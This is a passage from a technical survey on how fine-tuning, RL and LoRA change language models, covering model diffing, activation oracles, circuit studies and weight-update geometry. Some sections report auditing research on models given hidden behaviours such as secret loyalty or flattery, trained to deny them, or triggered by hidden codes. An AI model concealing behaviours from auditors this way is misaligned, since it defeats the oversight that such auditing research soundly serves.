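Developers rarely train a model on a single subject. When Minder and colleagues compared three pretrained models with their chat versions, they found little or nothing with the lens. The one apparent exception, in Qwen3 1.7B, came from seven Chinese tokens at one position, with meanings such as "under the condition". They used a public chat dataset because they did not have the developers' training data, so they could have missed some traces. They also tested models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images. These models showed almost no trace, but an agent with only the lens results still did better than one that could send 50 text prompts.

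This is a problem for research that uses narrow organisms as stand-ins for real training. A tool that finds what a baking model was taught may be detecting a constant shift that ordinary chat training doesn't produce. This problem affects some of the evidence for crosscoders, because Kassem and colleagues tested theirs on narrow organisms. Their results show that their crosscoder can find a narrow change, but not that it would find a hidden tendency acquired during months of varied training. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training set while checking that the model still learns what it is supposed to.

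### Asking a model what changed

The lens produces lists of words and odd pieces of text, which someone still has to interpret. Other researchers have trained models to write sentences describing a change.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 small LoRA fine-tunes of a model, each with a favourite topic that it brought up only when a message began with a particular code. They then trained one further LoRA adapter on 4,660 of these. When added to any of the fine-tuned models, the adapter was supposed to make it answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" correctly. They tested it on the remaining 100, and did the same with models trained on sets of news stories, where the answer was the headline behind the stories. These are the average scores for Qwen3-4B, on a scale from 1 to 5:

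| Adapter | Models with a hidden topic | Models trained on news stories |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news stories | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter works well on the kind of change it was trained to describe but fails on the other. The topic adapter still worked with new kinds of trigger, such as an invisible character in the message, but an adapter trained to report the trigger itself got none of 100 right in any of the five models tested. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model can report a behaviour by producing some version of it, whereas reporting a trigger may require running the trigger's detector backwards. They leave open whether the adapter reads the change in the weights or the activations that result from it.

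Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, aimed for a tool that can answer any question about any activation. An *activation oracle* is a LoRA fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the stream h at each placeholder, scaled to the length of the vector already there:

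h_new = h + |h| × v / |v|

The oracle learns from about a million examples. Most are questions about which words came just before or after the activation. The rest are questions about the instructions a model was given and yes-or-no questions about a text. All the activations come from the original model, so the oracle sees none from a fine-tuned version during training.

Oracles nevertheless recovered some of what fine-tuning had added. On models that hint at a secret word, they named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Ordinary chat made up 90% of these models' training data, so a crude constant shift is a less likely explanation. On models that had learned facts about fictional people, oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions from the person's name alone. Karvonen and colleagues also gave oracles the difference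 between two models' activations, using models trained on an equal mix of bad advice and ordinary chat. The oracles matched the Activation Difference Lens, with an average grade of 2 out of 5, and needed no tuning for the task. A 2 meant that the agent had identified the subject of the advice. Higher grades may have been impossible, since most of these models behaved normally on other subjects.

### How far to trust the answers

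An oracle always gives an answer, which can be fluent but wrong. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested the released oracles on reasoning by Qwen3 models and judged 49.4% of their answers vague or generic. Other answers were invented. For example, while the model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle reported uncertainty about the number of fish in a pond.

An oracle's answer may be correct without reflecting any deeper state of the model. Most of an oracle's training teaches it to reconstruct nearby words, so it can often recover the text and answer from that, a problem called *text inversion*. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* controls for this in one experiment. The model received either a complete problem or one missing a key fact, and the researchers inserted the same words into its reasoning in both cases. The oracle read the activations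 at those words and had to judge whether information was missing. Although the model's state differed between the two cases, the oracle gave the same judgement in 53 of 54 pairs.

Oracles did well at detecting a weak steering vector, picking up an added "pirate" direction before the model's text visibly changed. Narrow fine-tuning may act much like adding a constant vector, which would help explain why oracles seem to perform better on model organisms than on ordinary reasoning.

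Later work tries to make oracles more reliable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways of estimating how far to trust an oracle's answer. For free-text answers, the best was to sample 20 answers and see how often they agree. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes better conversational training data and using activations from several layers at once. An oracle built from a model that already hides a word rarely recovers that word, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such blind spots for particular concepts. An auditor therefore needs a version of the model from before the suspect training, which the Activation Difference Lens also requires.

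In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools of this kind help with a full investigation. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and then trained it not to admit the behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses. With chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had a second model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. It raised the success rate to 58.0% without using the target's internals.

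The internal tools included activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and steering, but not the Activation Difference Lens. On models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. Half of those conversations were ordinary chat, so the document-trained models may have been easier to read partly because their training was narrower. Another difference is that the documents described the behaviour, while the conversations only demonstrated it.

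## Does fine-tuning build new mechanisms or redirect old ones?

Suppose a model could summarise contracts before fine-tuning and no longer does so afterwards. Training may have destroyed the mechanism for summarising, meaning the set of components that produced the summaries, or it may have left the mechanism intact and changed how the model uses the mechanism's output. Similarly, when a model improves, the improvement may come from a new mechanism or from better use of an old one.

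One view is that fine-tuning puts a thin *wrapper* over abilities the model already has. If so, a lost ability should still be readable in the activations, and deleting a few components or retraining briefly should bring it back. A small intervention should also make the base model show the "new" behaviour. If fine-tuning builds new mechanisms instead, no small intervention should produce the behaviour in the base model. And if it destroys old ones, relearning a lost ability should take about as long as learning it from scratch.

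### Counting letters

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "wrapper". They used artificial tasks so they would know which abilities each model started with. They made some models with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program directly into transformer weights, and trained other small transformers on strings from a formal grammar.

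In the main experiment, a model first learned to count letters in a string, almost always the letter a. Fine-tuning then taught it to count b's, but the researchers rigged the data so that each string had exactly one more b than a. The model could therefore get the right answer by counting a's and adding one:

answer = g(f(x)), where f(x) is the number of a's and g(n) = n + 1

Here f is the old ability and g is the wrapper. The shortcut correctly gives 3 for "aabbb", but it also gives 3 for "aabbbbb", which has five b's. Models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining took this shortcut and did well only on strings built so that it gives the right answer.

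When the fine-tuning learning rate was a hundredth of the pretraining rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of a's and damaged the counting of b's. A probe could still read the number of a's from the activations. Retraining gave weaker evidence that the original ability had survived. These models needed about 3,000 steps to count a's perfectly again, compared with 4,500 for a model that had only learned to count b's. Models that had often counted b's during pretraining needed only 100 to 1,000 steps.

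The result also depended on the learning rate. At a tenth of the pretraining learning rate, the probe did worse on models that had taken the shortcut. In the compiled models, attention stayed on the a's after fine-tuning unless the researchers both raised the learning rate and removed the rigged pattern.

Jain and colleagues then moved closer to real text by taking small models that write children's stories and fine-tuning them to leave out plot twists. Several versions still wrote many twists, but in the two most successful ones, the share of stories with twists fell to 12%, the same as in a model that had never seen a twist in training. After 30 steps of retraining to write twists, the share rose to 44% and 56% in those two versions, compared with 31% in the model that had never seen twists. So fine-tuning had hidden much of the ability without erasing it.

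### The same circuit after fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the same pattern in Meta's language model LLaMA-7B. They tested entity tracking with prompts that list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q...") and end with "Box F contains the". Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy on this unrelated task from 66% to 82%.

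The researchers used *activation patching* to find the components responsible. They ran the model on two prompts, saved an activation from one run and inserted it at the same place in the other. If the answer changes, that activation carries information the model uses. Using a variant that patches the connections between components, they found a *circuit* of 72 attention heads.

Patching also showed that the heads carry the position of the correct box, and that later heads fetch the object at that position. In one test, the researchers took activations from a prompt that asked about its third box and inserted them while the model processed a prompt that asked about its first. The model then tended to name the object in the third box of the prompt it was processing.

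The researchers then tested these 72 heads in three fine-tuned models, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 |

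The original heads account for only six or seven of the 16 points of accuracy gained through fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues stress that the old circuit gives at least 88% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, but the base model's accuracy of 0.66 is already 80% of the fine-tuned 0.82. A new search in the two arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, which included most of the original ones. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so among the attention heads, fine-tuning had enlarged the mechanism without changing how it worked. The tests left all the MLP layers in place, so they could not show whether the mechanism had changed there.

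In another test, the researchers ran both models on the same prompt and patched the outputs of selected heads from the fine-tuned model into LLaMA-7B. Patching the heads that fetch the object raised LLaMA-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. That alone is weak evidence, because the output of those heads contains the answer. Patching the heads that only pass on the position also helped substantially, which is more informative. The base model could use the fine-tuned model's activations without any translation, so the two models still encoded this information in much the same way.

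### What RL and preference training add

A single feature can strongly control a behaviour learned through RL. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by RL to call software tools, using a crosscoder that reserved part of its dictionary for each model. Strengthening one feature from the RL model's part raised the share of test prompts on which that model named a correct tool by 65 percentage points. In one example, the model originally asked the user for more details, but with the feature strengthened it wrote a well-formed call to a function that splits lists. The feature responds to the layout of a tool call followed by a reply.

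This doesn't show that RL created the ability to use tools. The researchers strengthened the feature in the RL model, which had already learned the task, and did not look for a prompt that would bring out tool use in the base model. They say the base model may already have had the ability. When they replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction of them, the model named the right tool 6.8% of the time, up from zero, but never in the right format. This could mean choosing a tool relies partly on shared features and the format on new ones. But the crosscoder had learned from both models, so it may have supplied the information itself. The 65-point figure is the best result from many settings on 40 prompts, and the researchers did not repeat the test on new prompts.

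Preference training seems to add even less when a model has already learned to follow instructions. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) compared Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B before and after SimPO, a preference method related to DPO, and found no features exclusive to either version. When they compared each version with the original pretrained model, they found 113 exclusive features in the instruction-tuned model and 92 in the SimPO version, out of dictionaries of 114,688. Crosscoders favour shared features, so a count of zero doesn't prove that SimPO added nothing.

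Boughorbel and colleagues also report large percentage changes in what the exclusive features do, such as a 43.8% rise in linguistic capabilities. That rise is from a share of 6.25% to 8.99%, or from about seven features in one model to eight in the other. A difference of one feature means little because the two counts come from separately trained dictionaries.

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six preference methods on three small models that already followed instructions. They sorted crosscoder features by comparing the length and direction of each feature's decoder vectors for the original and trained models. A shared feature could be kept, amplified (a longer vector after training), attenuated (a shorter one) or redirected (one pointing in a new direction). All six methods kept most features. DPO redirected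 more features, while ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary SFT, attenuated many.

The researchers also trained probes to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, and had a language model grade each model's answers. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B:

| Method | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁷) | Probe accuracy | Answer grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.844 | 6.33 |
| PPO | 30 | 0.847 | 6.23 |
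| SimPO | 5 | 0.846 | 6.62 |
| DPO | 5 | 0.803 | 6.45 |
| GRPO | 10 | 0.946 | 6.36 |
| KTO | 5 | 0.958 | 6.31 |
| ORPO | 50 | 0.786 | 2.12 |

KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, made preferences much easier to read from the model's activations but didn't improve its answers, while DPO made preferences harder to read without making the answers worse. How clearly a model represents preferences is therefore a poor measure of how well it acts on them.

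ORPO nearly ruined this model, so the attenuated features may be a sign of damage rather than a typical effect of the method, especially as ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's. In SmolLM3, another of the three models, neither DPO nor ORPO noticeably changed the probe's accuracy. The sorting of features also covers only a small part of each dictionary, because about 95% of the entries were never active.

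### Knowing how and knowing when

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and they often backtrack, dropping one approach to try another. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated where backtracking comes from in a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on reasoning text from DeepSeek's R1 model. Training one model on another's output is called *distillation*.

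Researchers had a base model read text written by a reasoning model fine-tuned from it, and recorded the base model's activations shortly before each point where the text backtracked. They subtracted the average activation to get a direction. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack more, about as effectively as a direction taken from the reasoning model. Adding either direction to the base model never caused backtracking. The base model therefore already had the representation, but only the fine-tuned model used it to backtrack.

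This is evidence for a position between the two views, in which fine-tuning connects an old representation to a new behaviour. It comes from a single pair of models, and the researchers measured backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm". The direction was also active in many passages without backtracking, so it is probably only part of the mechanism.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that step. The base model then generated the answer while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different tokens, the autoencoder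 identified the kind of step and the matching vector steered the base model.

The researchers measured how much of the accuracy gap this hybrid closed:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On school mathematics, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5% and its RL-trained version scored 97.2%. The hybrid, which is the base model with steering vectors added on some tokens, scored 95.5%, closing 94% of the gap. Across four RL-trained models and three problem sets, hybrids closed about 76% of the gap on average, with steering on only 5% to 12% of tokens. For four distilled models, they closed an average of 11%. Random vectors of the same length made the base model worse. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation also teaches new steps.

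Recovery averaged 76% but varied by model. On the two harder sets of problems, the RL-trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters recovered only 49% to 60%. The vectors also give the hybrid more than timing, because the researchers trained them to reproduce the reasoning model's tokens. Still, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that one trained steering vector, added at any of many layers, recovers a substantial fraction of the gain from full fine-tuning.

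The low figure for distilled models could mean that they learned new steps or, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, that the method failed to find the right vectors. Recovery was close to zero for the two smallest models and between 12% and 32% for the two largest, perhaps because larger base models can already perform more of the steps. One of the models with almost no recovery was the distilled Llama that Ward and colleagues studied, which fits their finding that its base model has a direction for backtracking but doesn't use it to backtrack.

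### Can RL solve problems that the base model cannot?

Other researchers study this question using only the model's outputs. They sample k attempts at each problem and measure *pass@k*, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. If a base model solves each of two problems on 1% of attempts, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is about 92%. If RL then makes the model solve one problem on 90% of attempts and the other never, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

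In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models did better with one attempt in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but their base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

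Part of the explanation is how common RL methods compute their training signal. GRPO samples a group of attempts at a problem and gives each attempt an *advantage*, which says how strongly to reinforce or discourage it:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that problems like this are the ones a model would need to learn from to go beyond its base model.

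To address this, they picked 20 problems in each of three rounds, ten that the model first solved after slightly more than 32 attempts and ten that were just out of its reach in 256. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to these problems and then ran ordinary RL. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while RL alone lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing steps, so this doesn't show that RL can find them by itself.

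Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled RL did expand the range of problems a model could solve. This seriously challenges the idea that RL only makes existing solutions more likely, and it suggests that the result of Yue and colleagues depends partly on how long the RL runs were. But even a clear gain at every k tested would not prove that the model had a new mechanism, because pass@k can measure whether a model has become able to solve a problem in practice, but not what changed inside it. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will succeed about once in a million attempts, so it will almost certainly fail 256 times in a row. If RL on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will solve this problem 36% of the time without having learned any new kind of step.

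### New facts and longer training

Facts absent from pretraining are harder to explain on the wrapper view. A wrapper can only transform what the old mechanism produces, so it cannot supply the birthplace of a person researchers have just invented. If a model fine-tuned on a document about that person can later give the birthplace without seeing the document again, training must have stored the answer in its weights.

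The model may still store and retrieve the new fact using mechanisms it had before fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles, which were trained on the original model, could answer some questions about fictional people whom only the fine-tuned models had learned about. At least some of the new facts were therefore in a form the oracles could already read.

Continued pretraining is further from the conditions in which Jain and colleagues found wrappers. They limited their claim to fine-tuning on a smaller dataset, with a learning rate often ten to a thousand times lower than in pretraining. The later pretraining stages of Olmo 3 used far more text, and none of the experiments on circuits and wrappers covers training on that scale. Pretraining builds a model's abilities from random weights using the same kind of gradient steps, so in principle enough further training could build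 new mechanisms too.

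## Where in the weights do different training methods leave their changes?

Subtracting a model's old weights from its new ones gives a complete record of what training changed. That record is as large as the model, so researchers summarise it by counting how many weights changed, or by measuring how many independent directions the change has and how strong each one is. These measurements are quite different for LoRA, full fine-tuning (which trains every weight) and RL, though some of the difference comes from how computers round numbers.

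### Singular values and LoRA

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices, and each matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. The *singular value decomposition* writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the dot product of the input with v, multiplies it by σ, and outputs u scaled by the result. The v vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the u vectors. The numbers σ are the *singular values*, listed from largest to smallest, and the u and v vectors are the *singular vectors*. If σ₁ is 3 and σ₂ is 1, an input of length 1 along v₁ comes out with length 3 along u₁, while an input along v₂ keeps its length. The first few parts therefore have the strongest effect. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of singular values above zero.

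The low-rank matrix that LoRA adds to W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model uses

W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scale. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA with rank 16 trains 131,072 numbers in place of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model is identical to the original when training begins. However long training lasts, BA never has more than 16 non-zero singular values, so the whole change to that matrix has to fit into 16 directions.

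### Intruder dimensions

This limit affects the singular vectors of the tuned weights. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on LLaMA2-7B, trained on mathematics or code, and on RoBERTa, a smaller model from 2019. They compared each of the ten leading singular vectors of a tuned matrix with the most similar one in the original matrix. Full fine-tuning nearly always left a close match, but LoRA produced some leading vectors that were almost perpendicular to every original one. The researchers named these *intruder dimensions*. They appeared in LLaMA2-7B at LoRA ranks up to 256, but not at rank 2,048 when the model was trained on mathematics.

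A vector can be almost perpendicular to each of the old singular vectors, even though together they span the whole space. In 100 dimensions, the squared overlaps of a random unit vector with 100 mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, so they average 0.01, and a typical overlap is about 0.1. Suppose the largest singular value of W is 5, and training adds 10uvᵀ, where u and v are random unit vectors. The largest singular value of the new matrix is a little above 10, and the matching singular vector points almost exactly along u, so it has little overlap with any of the old ones.

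Shuttleworth and colleagues found that models with more intruders had also forgotten more, which they measured as a higher loss on text like the pretraining data. To test whether the intruders were the cause, they took the strongest intruder in each matrix and multiplied its singular value by a factor λ, where 1 leaves it alone and 0 removes it. These are the results for LLaMA2-7B after training on mathematics, as percentage changes from the unmodified fine-tuned model:

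| LoRA rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| 64 | +0.3% | −14.2% | −5.8% | −29.1% |
| 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |

Shrinking the intruder dimensions a little removed a fair amount of the forgetting with almost no loss of performance on the fine-tuned task. Shrinking them a lot substantially hurt that performance at rank 16, so at that rank they also held part of what the model had learned. In a control test, shrinking singular vectors of similar strength from before fine-tuning made forgetting worse.

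Intruders can't be the only cause of forgetting, though. Full fine-tuning produces almost no intruders, yet it usually forgot more than LoRA after training on a single task. But LoRA lost earlier abilities faster than full fine-tuning when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row and merged each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task. Intruders accumulated from task to task in that setup.

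### How strong an update has to be

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a formula for when an intruder should appear. They multiply a finished LoRA update by a number s, so that s = 1 is the update as trained, and predict the first intruder at

s* = θ / (γσ₁(BA))

The denominator is the strength of the update's strongest direction. The numerator, θ, is the strength a new direction needs to stand out from the old matrix. If θ is 6 and the update's strongest direction has strength 3, s* is 2, so doubling the update should make an intruder appear. If that direction has strength 12, s* is 0.5, so the update as trained should already produce one.

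Calculating θ takes only the old singular values. For a square matrix,

θ = 1 / (average over i of z / (z² − σᵢ²))

where z is a number just above the largest singular value. (Other shapes need an extra term.) The formula comes from random matrix theory and assumes that the new direction is random relative to the old ones. For a large square matrix of random numbers, θ is half the largest singular value. So a new direction can reach the top while it is still weaker than the old leader, because the rest of the matrix adds to its strength.

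This was tested on 18 LoRA updates to seven models, with 9,840 scans of individual matrices. Each scan covered 25 values of s and recorded the first at which one of the ten leading singular vectors had an overlap below 0.5 with every old one. Averaged over the 18 updates, 82% of the predictions were within a factor of two.

Much simpler predictors do nearly as well. Giving every matrix in an update the same threshold, the median for that update, scores 83%, but finding the median requires running the scans. A rule that replaces θ with the largest old singular value, based on a sketch by Shuttleworth and colleagues, scores 71%. It also ranks the matrices slightly better than the new formula does (rank correlation 0.72 against 0.66). Xie and Alanwar raised the score to 98% by combining two ways of deciding where the top of the old spectrum lies. They chose this combination after seeing their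 own results, but it then scored 99.7% on six updates that other people had trained.

The threshold also indicates roughly when a model starts to break down. Xie and Alanwar measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. For one Llama 3.1 8B update with a median threshold of 1.74, the model's perplexity was 7.2 with the update as trained, 13.7 at twice the strength and 15,562 at four times. With a Qwen update whose median threshold was 3.80, perplexity was still 7.8 at four times the strength. In a Mistral update, 91% of the matrices already had intruders as trained, and doubling the update's strength raised perplexity from 9.7 to 9,092.

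Larger updates do more damage regardless of which matrices they change, so the researchers also compared changes of equal total size. In Mistral, strengthening only the matrices that were past their thresholds according to the formula raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340. An equally large change to the other matrices raised it to 39. The difference was much smaller in Llama and Qwen, a factor of about 1.5.

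Full fine-tuning creates almost no intruders because it spreads its change across many weak directions. In the same measurements, the change covered roughly 350 to 400 directions per matrix, and the strongest typically reached less than 1% of the threshold.

The formula is mostly useful for detecting when an update is too strong. Capping the strength of each matrix's update in Mistral cut forgetting by 62%, but reducing all the updates uniformly worked about as well, and halving the learning rate cut forgetting by 76%.

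### RL changes few of the stored weights

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after training. RL or preference training changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, while SFT changed 85% to 94%. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, more than 8,000 steps of RL changed only 14% of the weights.

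The changed weights were spread throughout the network. Nearly every matrix had a similar share of them, except the small sets of weights that rescale the residual stream, which hardly changed. When the researchers repeated a training run with a different random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. They also retrained models with every weight frozen except those that had changed in the original run. The retrained models did at least as well on their tests as the ordinarily trained ones, and 94% of the weights matched in one case and 90.5% in the other. Those figures somewhat overstate the similarity, because the frozen weights were bound to match.

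Although few weights changed, the matrix of changes had at least 99% of the highest possible rank. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) shows that such a number means little without a comparison. For example, a matrix might have one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1. Counting every singular value above 1% of the largest gives 100 directions. The *stable rank*, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, is (100 + 99)/100, or about 2. Both numbers are correct, but the count ignores how much stronger the first direction is.

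Altaf ran SFT on a small Qwen model. The weight update had 97% of full rank when every direction was counted equally, against 99.6% for pure noise. Its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise, because it had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The shape of an update is also a poor guide to what the model learned. Training on Wikipedia or on code produced much the same shape, and so did DPO, even after Altaf randomly swapped half of the preference labels. Text with scrambled word order produced the most concentrated update.

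The weak tail may not matter much for RL either. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that LoRA matched full RL training even at rank 1. That would be surprising if the gains depended on thousands of independent directions.

### What rounding hides

Most released models store each weight in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit format with two or three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, so a weight there has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. RL often uses a learning rate around 0.000003, and Adam, the usual training algorithm, moves a weight by roughly that much per step. A weight near 0.02 therefore needs about 20 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. The stored value of a weight near 0.0005 can change after one step, because the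 gaps there are 32 times smaller.

The small steps still add up if the training software keeps a *master copy* of the weights in 32 bits, even though the model computes with a rounded copy. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded both copies during RL on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. Each step changed 99.5% of the master weights, but after rounding, only 0.6% of the weights changed in bfloat16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. Without a master copy, the small steps are lost. In Altaf's first experiments, which stored weights only in bfloat16, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed.

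The learning rate matters as much as the number format. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that rates above about 0.000005 made their RL runs unstable, so RL has to use steps small enough for rounding to hide. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Both papers also cite work in which the sparsity largely disappeared with 32-bit weights.

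Zhu and colleagues also point out a problem with how Mukherjee and colleagues measured unchanged weights. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so 0.000001 and 0.000002 would count as equal, even though one is twice the other and they are easily distinguishable in bfloat16. With a tolerance that scales with the size of the weight, the share of unchanged weights was 36% to 92% after RL and 0.6% to 19% after SFT. RL still left more weights unchanged than SFT, but the difference was less extreme for some models.

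Rounding hides a change only while the total movement is small. At a learning rate of 0.000001, 3,000 steps in the same direction would move a weight by about 0.003, which is 50 times the movement needed to change the stored value of a weight of 0.02. If the steps were randomly up or down, the weight would typically move only about 0.00005 and could easily keep its stored value. When a weight looks the same after a long RL run, its steps probably mostly cancelled out, so the lack of change reflects the training signal as well as the number format.

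Mukherjee and colleagues think RL leaves most weights unchanged mainly because it trains on text the model already finds likely. SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while SFT on outside text left 7% unchanged. The two cases used different models and possibly different learning rates, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the text.

### The three-gate account

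Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with three "gates" that each RL update passes through. The first limits its size. RL trains on the model's own attempts, and common methods restrict how far one step can change the output probabilities. For a small change Δ in the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is approximately

½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F is a matrix that records how sensitive the outputs are to each direction in weight space. If the KL divergence is at most K, and F is at least μ along every direction the update can take, then Δ can be no longer than about √(2K/μ). An explicit penalty on KL divergence isn't necessary for this, which fits a result from Mukherjee and colleagues. With such a penalty 69.8% of the weights stayed the same, and without it 68.8%.

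The second gate is the structure of the pretrained model. According to Zhu and colleagues, it steers updates away from the strongest singular directions, where a small change would disturb the outputs most. The third gate is rounding, which hides the smallest updates.

The mathematics supports the first gate better than the second. To show that the leading singular vectors barely rotate, Zhu and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the rotation by dividing the size of the weight change by the gap between neighbouring singular values. That limit applies to any small change in any direction, so it can't show that RL updates favour some directions over others. It may also be too loose to be useful. Xie and Alanwar tried a similar limit on their LoRA updates, and the gaps in real models were so small that the limit was uninformative in all 9,840 scans. RL updates are generally smaller, which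 tightens the limit, but nobody has shown that they are small enough to make it informative.

The evidence for steering therefore comes from experiments. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one typical matrix, 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. The weights that contribute most to the strong singular directions also changed less often than expected by chance. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled two layers of a model without changing its outputs. The weights that RL then changed in those layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run only at chance level, while the other layers kept their usual overlap.

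Rounding could produce some of this by itself. A smaller change is enough to alter the rounded value of a small weight, so small weights will tend to register as changed in every run. Large weights, which often contribute most to the strong directions, will tend to look unchanged. Scrambling a layer also changes which of its weights are small. Comparing the 32-bit master copies would separate the two explanations, but developers usually release only the rounded weights.

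Other evidence depends less on rounding. Zhu and colleagues compared SFT and RL versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that did about equally well on mathematics. RL had rotated the leading singular vectors far less than SFT had. They also used RL to train only half of a smaller model's weights at a time. Training the half tied to the strong directions gave an average score of 53.8 on four mathematics tests, training the other half gave 55.4, and training all the weights gave 57.4. This suggests that RL makes better use of weights outside the strong directions, though the difference is modest.

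However, a model can stop working even if its singular values stay stable. Altaf added random noise, as large as the change from post-training, to a model's weights. The effective rank, which measures how evenly the singular values are spread, hardly changed, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 60% to 5%.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation uses the model's own text, as RL does, but a stronger model supplies a signal for every token, much as in SFT. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, compared the three methods on Qwen3-8B:

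| Measurement | SFT | On-policy distillation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
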